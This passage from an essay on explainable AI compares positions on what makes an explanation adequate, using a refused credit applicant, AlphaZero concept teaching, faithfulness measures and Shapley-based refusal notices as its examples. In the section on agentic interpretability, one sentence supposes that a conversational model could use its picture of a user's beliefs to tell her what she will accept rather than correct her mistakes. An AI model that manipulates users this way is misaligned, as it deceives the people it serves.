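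Wachter and colleagues draw on the theory of knowledge to justify calling a counterfactual an explanation. Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains a person's belief in p if the person would not believe p unless q were true. The belief may still be foolish. If someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust but is not evidence of honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual describes the model without showing whether the model is right.

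The ideal counterfactual changes the facts as little as possible. If x is the applicant's data, f the model, y′ the output she wants and d a measure of distance, the method looks for the altered data x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′.

The refused applicant uses 90% of her credit limit and has two missed payments and three years of history. For her, the condition is that the score s must not exceed 0. Measuring the distance is harder, because it requires a common scale for credit use, missed payments and years. One option is to count each missed payment as one unit, decide how many percentage points of credit use also make one unit, and add up the changes.

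| Change that reverses the refusal | Distance if 30 points of credit use equal one missed payment | Distance if 25 points do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut credit use to 23% | 2.23 | 2.68 |
| Clear one missed payment and cut credit use to 50% | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| Clear both missed payments and cut credit use to 76% | 2.47 | 2.56 |

On the 30-point scale, the nearest answer is for the applicant to pay down her debt and leave the missed payments alone. On the 25-point scale, it is to clear both missed payments and pay down much less debt. At about 27 points, the three answers are practically tied. All three are true of the model, and nothing in the model determines which scale to use. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance open and suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one. If the applicant saw all three answers, she could choose the one she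 can afford. In a model with hundreds of features, however, the list of near answers could be very long, and the bank would again have to select which ones to show.

Some answers are useless, such as that another twenty years of credit history would also bring her score down to 0. On a scale that treated ten years as equal to one missed payment, this would be the nearest change. A developer can exclude features that nobody can alter, such as age, and Wachter and colleagues mention the "mutability" of a variable as a reason to prefer one counterfactual to another. Features that depend on each other are harder to handle. The definition holds all other variables constant, but money the applicant spends on missed payments is no longer available to reduce her balance. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating linked changes together, for example a higher income along with the change of career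 that would bring it. This requires knowledge of how such facts affect each other, which their basic method was meant to do without.

A correct counterfactual can also be unwelcome to the bank, because the applicant could reach the 23% target by getting a higher credit limit instead of repaying her debt.

### Moving the person towards the model

The approaches so far trim the explanation to suit what people already understand. Another approach is to teach people something new so that they can understand a more faithful explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023 preprint; published in the journal PNAS in 2025).

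When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues recorded the program's activations along the continuation it preferred (z⁺) and along worse ones that it had considered (z⁻). They then looked for a vector v, a direction in the space of activations, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

and took the solution with the smallest total of absolute entries, so that few components of the network were involved. Such a vector stands for a *concept*, something that the preferred line of play has more of than its foils. To see whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether this student then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping concepts that patterns from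 AlphaZero's own games captured better than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each solved puzzles built on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's chosen continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

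These results are encouraging but limited. A "right" answer meant AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The two tests used different puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty may have varied. All four players studied AlphaZero's solutions, which makes it hard to separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers did separate the two for the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those networks improved much less. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on a concept in the first test but missed it on the same concept in the last. The filters had already discarded nearly everything that a weaker copy of AlphaZero failed to learn, so the experiment can't show how much of a model's knowledge people could acquire.

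*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a large language model help its user understand it through conversation. The model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapt its explanations to her. If she had said earlier that she knew nothing about gravitational waves, for example, the model would take that into account. The approach gives up completeness, because a conversation covers only what one user needs and asks about. It also depends on the model's cooperation, because a model with a good picture of what its user believes could use it to tell her what she will accept just as easily as to correct her mistakes.

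### Comforting falsehoods

Critics argue that this standard allows explanations that are comforting but false. If people like explanations that are simple, coherent and addressed to them personally, a developer can write a false explanation that has those qualities, so Herman's warning about persuasive explanations applies here. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls describing a model as if it had human intentions a "double-edged sword", since this can make an explanation more plausible without making it faithful.

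Critics can use parts of Miller's survey against this view. He writes that when the goal is to generate trust, simplicity, generality and coherence should count "beside or even above likelihood". He also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. A bank could cite that to defend the letter that blames low income. But Miller also says that a good explanation must be true, though truth is never enough, and he distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, which means arguing that the decision was good. The view is stronger without the passages about trust, which fit badly with these commitments.

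The best defence of this view is *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which argues that even a faithful explanation can mislead if it doesn't fit the way people read it. Its main case is a text classifier in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor gives the answer from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably had no other input.

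Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system classifying a review whose writer was "disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews and that people highlight words like "disappointed". Because of "Iran", it classifies the review as negative, but it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then outputs "negative". A reader will conclude that "disappointed" determined the verdict, although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed it. Experiments suggest that this weakness also exists in real systems. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess a system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. For one system that classified film reviews, the guesses were right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This shows that nothing in the design prevented the predictor from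 using the positions, but doesn't prove that it used them.

They therefore require that an explanation accurately describe the causes of the output and that the model behave as the explanation leads people to expect. They reject plausibility outright. They argue that the person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision and has no interest in being persuaded that it was right, and that a persuasive explanation comes close to a lie when the model is wrong.

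To meet both requirements, Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order of the steps. The model first classifies the whole text. Software then selects some words and checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone, so a reader can correctly take them as sufficient evidence for the answer. The method can also be contrastive. In one example, a model had filed a news item about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones under science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model gave the right answer, but adding back just the word "Siemens" made it wrong again. A developer would know from this where to look. The guarantee is still narrow, because words that suffice on their own may not be the ones the model relied on when it had the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg also show the method only on misclassified articles that they selected as illustrations, so whether readers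 interpret the selected words as intended remains open.

If an explanation must be true, the bank can no longer send the letter about low income, and this view and the first position disagree only about what an explanation may leave out. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that her credit use was the largest difference between her and an approved customer who used 30% of his limit. She cuts her own use to 30%, applies again and is refused with a score of 0.2. Rudin would blame what the explanation left out. A follower of Miller would say the bank had told her how she compared with someone else when her question was what to change.

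## The view that adequacy depends on the explanation's purpose

The bank's comparison with a customer who used 30% of his limit didn't answer the applicant's question, but a developer checking how the model weights credit use might have found it adequate. Supporters of the third position conclude that nobody can judge an explanation before knowing which question it has to answer.

### A why-question has three parts

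The most precise version of this idea comes from the philosophy of science. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the *topic*, the fact the person asks about. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes P and serves the same purpose as Miller's foil. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of fact counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. Both answers are true, so only the context (who is asking, what they know and what they want) determines which one fits.

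Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story about a tower. A visitor asks why its shadow has to be so long, and his host cites the tower's height and the path of light. A maid later tells the visitor that the host built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had once declared his love. The host's answer gives a physical cause, but if the visitor wants a motive, the shadow explains the tower's height.

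The refused applicant and the bank's developer can both ask why the bank refused the application rather than approving it, and differ only in what they count as relevant (R). The applicant wants facts she can change, while the developer wants every term of the formula.

According to van Fraassen, an answer of the form "because A" makes only four claims: that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A stands in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives. This may be too permissive. The applicant's income may be low, so the letter citing it could meet the requirement that A be true. The letter then fails only if R admits nothing but factors in the bank's formula. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the theory has no adequate way to restrict R. If the bank may choose R freely, it can choose one that makes the letter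 acceptable.

Van Fraassen offers ways to rank answers, though he has "rather less confidence" in them. A good answer is probable, favours the fact being explained over its alternatives, and isn't made irrelevant by a better answer. In one example, a university admits women at a lower rate than men because women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. "Janet is a woman" therefore seems to explain Janet's rejection only until we know which department she applied to. An auditor who finds that a lender refuses one group more often needs to check whether another fact about the applicants makes group membership irrelevant in the same way.

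The theory also separates usefulness from truth. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of the same book, van Fraassen writes that caring more about one sort of question is no reason to think a theory that answers it is more likely to be true. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg refuse to count users' opinions as evidence of faithfulness. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues that pragmatic theories suit AI because they can take the audience into account, and raises the question of how such a theory can avoid becoming subjective.

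### True enough for a purpose

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shares the concern with audience and purpose but rejects van Fraassen's theory for lacking objectivity. He proposes that researchers aim at understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers usually require every part of an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this condition for opaque models. Understanding is less demanding. For example, a subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, yet passengers understand the network better from it than from an accurate plan. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections.

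Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A representation is true enough if it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter for its intended use. He therefore accepts simplified models of opaque ones, provided they fit the original well enough, come with a clear account of where they fail, and are comprehensible to the intended user. A user such as a parole officer won't become a computer scientist and may have only a few minutes to understand the model. Páez complains that none of the methods in a large survey of the field came with real experiments on how long people need to understand them.

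He is stricter about explanations that only relate inputs to outputs. Someone who changes inputs and sees the decision change learns a few regularities, but can't predict the model's decisions in new cases without some understanding of how it works. He thinks settling for those regularities means trusting the model as one would trust an oracle. This counts against the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues recommend, though less for an applicant who needs one reliable route to approval than for a developer.

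The premise that opaque models rule out true explanations is too strong. Páez mentions the randomness in training, but a trained credit model normally gives the same score for the same application. The bank can therefore verify a counterfactual by running the model on it. His argument works better for explanations of the whole model, where some simplification is hard to avoid.

### Three levels of evaluation

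If adequacy depends on a task, the most direct way to measure it is to watch people perform that task. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of evaluation. The bank's explanations could go through all of them:

| Level | Who takes part | What the bank might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Intended users doing the real task | Whether refused applicants win approval when they apply again |
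| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Whether volunteers can pick which of two changes would reverse a refusal |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal score, such as the number of rules in a list |

Tests further down the table cost less to run, but their results are weaker evidence about real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formal scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the score tracks something people need. Without such experiments, a bank that shortens its rule lists because short lists score well is assuming that its applicants benefit. Sun also concludes, from work on several forms of explanation for language models, that no single form or metric is sufficient for every task.

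Measures of faithfulness are functionally grounded, since researchers can calculate them without human subjects. Supporters of the first position might take this as evidence that faithfulness concerns only the model and the explanation. The user's purpose would then determine how much faithfulness she needs, but not what faithfulness is.

### Three measures, three winners

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) challenge that separation, starting from three published measures. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, φ a list of feature attributions, and N the set of features an explanation names as important.

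- **Infidelity** tests whether the attributions predict how the score moves when the input changes. An analyst draws changes I at random, uses the attributions to predict the drop in the score, and averages the squared error: infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** tests whether the named features are enough by themselves. The analyst keeps only those features and records how much of the score disappears: sufficiency = s(x) − s(N alone). Lower is better.
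- **Comprehensiveness** tests whether the model depends on the named features. The analyst removes them and again records the drop: comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without N). Higher is better.

For the bank's original formula, sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree. Suppose a notice names credit use and missed payments, and "removing" a feature means giving it the value of the approved reference customer. Removing those two features lowers the applicant's score by 3.4, and removing all the others lowers it by 0.7. Together, the two drops equal the whole gap of 4.1. The drops add up to the whole gap whenever the formula is a plain sum, so among notices of equal length, a notice that does better on one measure also does better on the other.

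The agreement fails when features interact. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model of four features, each either present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone give 7, and features 3 and 4 alone give 6. The proof compares three lists of attributions by the two features with the highest values in each.

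| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attributions in the top row match the four single drops, so their infidelity is zero. But the two features they identify, 1 and 2, contribute almost nothing to the score without the others. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the other two rows in opposite orders. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 gives 6, so sufficiency ranks the middle row higher. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves 1, so comprehensiveness ranks the bottom row higher.

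The model is artificial, and the proof shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are. But the proof doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely. Adding a feature never lowers the score, and dividing all the numbers by 20 would turn the scores into ordinary probabilities.

### What a faithful explanation asserts

Shanklin and colleagues argue that all three measures can be right, because each tests the accuracy of a different assertion. If a bank names two features as the reasons for a refusal, it may mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Both are claims about the model, and either can be true without the other. The list doesn't show which claim the bank is making, so an auditor can't check it until someone settles what it means.

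They rewrite eight published measures in a common form to show where the choices lie. Each measure has to settle three matters:

1. **What the explanation asserts.** It may assert that the named features are enough, that the output depends on them, or that the attributions predict changes in the score.
2. **Which comparisons test the assertion.** An analyst may delete words, replace a borrower's data with a reference customer's, or blur part of an image, and may do so one feature at a time or in groups.
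3. **How to combine the results.** Most of the eight measures take an average. One calculates a correlation, so it rewards attributions that rise and fall with the changes in score even when their size is wrong.

The general demand for accuracy doesn't settle these points, so Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness an incompletely specified requirement. Once someone has made the three choices, an explanation has a definite degree of faithfulness, which the bank's preferences can't change. Purpose matters earlier, when someone decides which assertion is worth testing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement vague and wanted to complete it with the causal story that readers attribute to an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues add a way to identify which assertion each existing measure tests and to ask what would justify that choice.

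Their conclusion applies to a narrower sense of "faithfulness" than the ordinary one. The common form includes only measures that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, and only for attributions and lists of selected features, so, as expected, the eight measures share one standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the internal computation, as in the experiment that swapped Texas for California, has a different standard. The argument doesn't show that this standard depends on purpose, but even under it, a researcher has to decide which part of the computation to describe and in how much detail.

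### A notice that omits the most useful reason

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on the notices of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In 2022, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by *Shapley attribution*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They use it to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference customer among the model's inputs.

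As in the opening example, the software switches one factor at a time from the reference customer's values to the applicant's and credits each change in the score to the factor just switched. It then averages over all possible orders. For m factors, the share of factor g is

φ(g) = sum over all groups D that exclude g of [|D|! (m − |D| − 1)! / m!] × [v(D and g) − v(D)],

where v(D) is the score when the factors in D have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference customer's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of D switch before g.

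Under the bank's formula with the interaction, the opening applicant's Shapley shares are 2.4 for credit use and 2.8 for missed payments. Each is halfway between the figures from the two orders. Shapley shares always add up to the whole gap, without counting any part of a joint effect twice.

Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant for whom this division is unhelpful. A short credit history and high credit use add 4 to her log-odds of default together, but nothing separately. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. High credit use comes after the short history in half of all orders, where it is credited with the full 4, and it is credited with nothing in the other half. Its average share is therefore 2, and the short history's share is the same.

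| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

If the notice can list only two reasons, it lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either of the last two factors in the table would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

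Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. Suppose a short history or high credit use triggers a single penalty of 4, and she has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero and the notice might omit the penalty entirely. Shapley attribution would again give each factor 2.

The measures also conflict in the original case, which a lender might recognise. Suppose one notice names delinquency and inquiries, and a second names delinquency and short history. The second is better on comprehensiveness, because removing its factors lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for the first, as the penalty for the combination disappears. The first is better on sufficiency, because keeping only its factors lowers the score by 4, compared with 6.5 for the second, as a short history alone adds nothing. An applicant looking for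 something to correct has reason to prefer the second notice, while someone asking which two factors would have produced a high score on their own has reason to prefer the first.

### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods also conflict in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists about what they counted as disagreement between two explanations. They used the answers to build measures, such as whether two methods give the same top features and rank them in the same order. Across four datasets, the six attribution methods they compared often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate study, data scientists who faced such conflicts often settled them by ad hoc rules of thumb.

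Some of this disagreement may come from methods that measure different things. A method based on small changes to the input describes the model's behavior near one applicant, while a Shapley method compares her with a reference customer who may differ greatly from her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading it can be to confuse the two. Its results cover methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the gap between the output and a baseline. *Linearity* means that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Shapley methods have both properties. The paper proves that, for any fairly flexible class of models, including neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at tasks like telling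 whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

Suppose a score depends only on credit use, rising between 30% and 80% use and then dipping slightly. An applicant at 90% has a higher score than a reference customer at 30%, and completeness requires attributing the whole gap to credit use. If another model gave the same two scores but its score was still rising at 90%, credit use would receive the same attribution. Nobody can tell from that number whether using a little more credit would raise or lower the applicant's score, but the bank could find out by running the model at 91%. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model repeatedly for what the task requires. Their theorems describe worst cases and don't show that attributions mislead in most applications, but they do show that completeness and linearity can't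 guarantee a useful answer to every question.

People can similarly confuse questions about a model with questions about the world. Suppose a laboratory instrument's reading reflects both a disease and the room temperature. A good diagnostic model will use the temperature to correct the reading, so an attribution method may assign temperature high importance. A developer learns something true about the model from this, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that room temperature is a sign of the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Needs Formalization*, argue that popular methods often give importance to features that are unrelated to what the model predicts, and blame researchers for building methods before defining the problem. They want researchers to state the goal of an explanation formally, derive from it what a correct explanation would be, and test methods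 on data where the right answer is known. This is stricter than asking for an explanation that "helps clinicians", which is too vague a purpose to derive a test of correctness from.

### Who chooses the measure

Critics of the third position can object that it gives power to whoever provides the explanation. A lender can defend the notice about delinquency and inquiries by reporting its sufficiency, or the other notice by reporting its comprehensiveness. It can also choose a reference customer that supports the notice it prefers. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that providers can use the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations to select ones that are hard to contest. Kitcher and Salmon found the same problem in van Fraassen's theory, but here the provider stands to gain from exploiting it.

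The reply is that the provider must state the choice and justify it. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation that seems relative to context sometimes stops being so once someone states how it depends on the context. For example, "This notice is faithful" may be true by one measure and false by another, but "Removing these two factors lowers the score by 7, with this customer as the reference" is true or false for everyone. Shanklin and colleagues ask for a justification based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. Their framework also excludes measures that select comparisons based on their model scores, which would let a provider keep only the favourable ones.

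This requirement narrows the choice of reference. Refusal notices exist partly to show people where they fell short, which favours a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The applicant in the opening example needed her score to fall by 2.0. Her contributions would add up to that amount against a reference exactly on the line, but they add up to 4.1 against the customer who uses 30% of his limit.

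The aim of justifying a decision gives less guidance on how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues find that dividing these effects avoids counting the same effect twice but can hide the correction that would help most, and they leave open which consideration should prevail. Two lenders using the same model could therefore state opposite rules and each defend theirs honestly. Only one lender's explanation would lead the applicant with the wrong entry for credit use to check it.

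## The view that systems should be tested instead of explained

Supporters of the fourth position think that what matters is whether the model predicts default well. Neither lender's notice would show this, no matter how the lenders divided a joint effect. A bank can find out by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, and nobody has to understand the model to do so.

They also doubt that explanations give people what they want from them. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods often cannot guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements of blame, and that explainability should not be a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, unless it can do such things. Some explanations do help people plan, since the advice to cut credit use below 23% would have guided the first applicant correctly. Krishnan (2020) argues that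 people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue that goal directly. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. For example, an auditor who suspects that a lender treats women worse can compare refusals and defaults among men and women, and will learn more from that than from a chart of one woman's attributions.

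### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The best-known version of the argument comes from medicine. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls it reliabilism and cites the philosopher Alex John London as a proponent. On this view, doctors should judge a model by the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing its mechanism, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these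 participants developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, test results are a better reason to rely on a model than an account of how it works. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss diagnoses or order needless tests. He accepts that explanation can matter more in fields such as structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to derive a sound design from them.

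London also reads the pneumonia model's asthma pattern differently. He considers the model correct as a predictor of deaths under standard care. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive treatment, a task nobody had tested it for. His remedy resembles a drug's list of approved uses. Developers would name the task, test the model on data from several settings, look for conditions in which it becomes inaccurate, and compare it with existing care in a trial that measures outcomes patients care about. Hospitals would then keep checking it in use.

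Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion about decisions on individual patients in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021). They think the failures of current explanation methods can cause problems in these decisions, and they call rigorous internal and external validation "a more direct means" to the goals that people associate with explainability. Internal validation tests a system on new cases from the source that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere.

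A single accuracy figure isn't enough. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients from a large group and 45% of 100 patients from a small one, its overall accuracy of 90% hides the fact that it does worse than a coin toss for the small group. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, asks developers to check subgroups partly for this reason. It also treats predictive accuracy and benefit to patients as separate properties that need separate tests. A slightly less accurate model could help patients more if clinicians understood it well enough to notice its mistakes, so London's trial against existing care matters more than a comparison of models on stored data.

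One weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a model's accuracy depends on how a hospital collects its data. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a new scanner or a redesigned form can suddenly change how accurate a model is.

### A claimed paradox, and certification

Afroogh and colleagues go further and claim that explaining an opaque model through a surrogate is self-defeating. Call the opaque model M₁ and the surrogate M₂. If M₂ represents M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ is interpretable and the surrogate is unnecessary. If it doesn't, its relation to M₁ is unclear, and explaining that relation requires a third model, M₃. The same problem then arises for M₃, and so on without end. They liken this to Russell's paradox, the contradiction that follows from assuming there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

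Neither branch produces a contradiction. If an analyst finds a readable model that matches the opaque one exactly, the bank can keep only the readable model, as Rudin recommends. A perfect copy can also be just as opaque as the original, as when every parameter of a neural network is duplicated. If the match is inexact, the bank can find the surrogate's errors by comparing its outputs with the original's, so it doesn't need a third model. The comparison leaves a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't start an infinite regress.

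The practical proposal does not depend on the paradox. Afroogh and colleagues separate the scientific aim of understanding a model from the practical need to check its outputs, and assign the checking to experts in each field. These experts would set standard tests, sit on review panels and issue certificates recording how a system performed under controlled conditions. Audit trails would track its accuracy in different settings. Lay users would rely on the system because they trust the people who certified it, much as patients take a prescription on the word of a doctor and a pharmacist. For AI agents that choose which tools to call and in what order, the group wants tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agents run. Developers could keep studying how models work internally, as long as they did not present their findings to users as reasons for decisions about the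 world.

Certification works best where the correct answer eventually becomes known. A hospital can compare a flagged scan with a later biopsy. A bank learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have. Its model could reject thousands of reliable borrowers and still have an excellent record on the loans it approved. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model rejects and accept the losses.

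### Proving that the bank followed its own rule

Even a well-tested model protects nobody if the bank quietly uses a different one, or makes exceptions for friends. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, address this problem with tools from cryptography. Existing methods of oversight, as *Accountable Algorithms* points out, assume a human decision-maker and often fail for software, which has no intent for a court to judge. The alternative is to prove that an institution applied one rule to everyone, without publishing the rule. For the bank, it would work roughly like this:

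1. Before it decides any applications, the bank publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from its scoring rule and a secret random key. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, and the bank cannot feasibly find a second rule that fits the same string.
2. When an application arrives, the bank commits to the applicant's data in the same way and announces its decision.
3. It then issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. Anyone can check from this proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the announced decision, and the check reveals nothing else about the rule.

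The refused applicant could then be confident that the bank had judged her by the same formula as everyone else, without knowing what it was. A court could later order the bank to disclose the formula in private and use the commitment to confirm that it was the one the bank had used.

However, a bank can apply a rule consistently even if the rule is arbitrary, such as one that refuses everyone shorter than 1.7 metres. The bank could also prove particular facts about its rule, such as that it does not use race. But Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that constraints a programmer fixes in advance cannot guarantee an unbiased result, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. If past discrimination left one group with shorter credit histories, the bank's formula will score that group worse, even if the bank can prove that it applies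 the formula consistently and without using race.

### Making the seller answer for the result

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would let firms that sell AI systems choose how those systems work, provided that the law holds the firms accountable for what the systems do. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, Bryson (2019) compares this to auditing a bank, where the auditor asks for the accounts but doesn't need a map of the employees' synapses. She thinks regulators likewise don't need to know what each weight in a neural network does.

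Bryson makes an account of the mechanism optional, but firms would still have to provide a good deal of information. She wants every developer to keep decent records of how people built a system, since the law can hold only people responsible. For most commercial AI systems, she also wants logs of inputs and decisions, a way to vary the inputs and see when the output changes, or both. Her example is checking whether you would have got a loan if you had been a little taller or younger. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, so she disagrees only slightly with the second position.

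This scheme is appealing because a lender that has to pay for wrongful refusals will study its own model whenever that is the cheapest way to prevent them. But liability works only if wronged applicants find out. Someone refused a loan because of a clerical error has no reason to complain until she discovers the error, and the lender has little reason to look for it.

### Whether people meet the standard themselves

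Bryson's remark about synapses is part of a wider dispute about whether AI is held to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people explain decisions by giving reasons, such as an applicant's missed payments, and that nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains. On this view, requiring an account of a machine's inner mechanism holds the machine to a higher standard than a loan officer.

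Even the reasons people give for their own choices are often wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

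The choices in these experiments were trivial, and a loan officer who follows a written policy has better grounds for saying why he refused an applicant. But when officers use discretion, the experiments give some reason to doubt their explanations.

The unreliability of human reasons is just as good an argument for asking more of people as for being lenient with machines, and institutions already ask more of people when they require written criteria or a second signature. Stated reasons can also be useful even when they don't accurately describe someone's thinking. If an officer says that the bank refuses anyone with two missed payments, the next applicant can hold the bank to that rule, even if the officer acted on a hunch.

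Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022, arguing that in some situations algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people. One reason to agree is that a prejudiced loan officer affects only the files he handles, while a flawed model scores every applicant. People also know roughly what mistakes other people make, but few radiologists would have guessed that a network was diagnosing pneumonia from the word "portable". The stricter standard is also easier for a machine to meet, because a bank can run its model on a thousand altered versions of one application, which it can't do with an employee. That repeatability also supports the case for testing, since it makes a model's accuracy much easier to measure than a person's.

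### One applicant and one wrong entry

Testing measures how well a model performs across a group, but the refused applicant needs to know about her own case. Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need it to advocate for themselves. To argue her case to the bank, the applicant has to know what rules the bank uses and how it applied them to her. A certificate that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't help her do this, because she can't tell whether she is among the other 5%.

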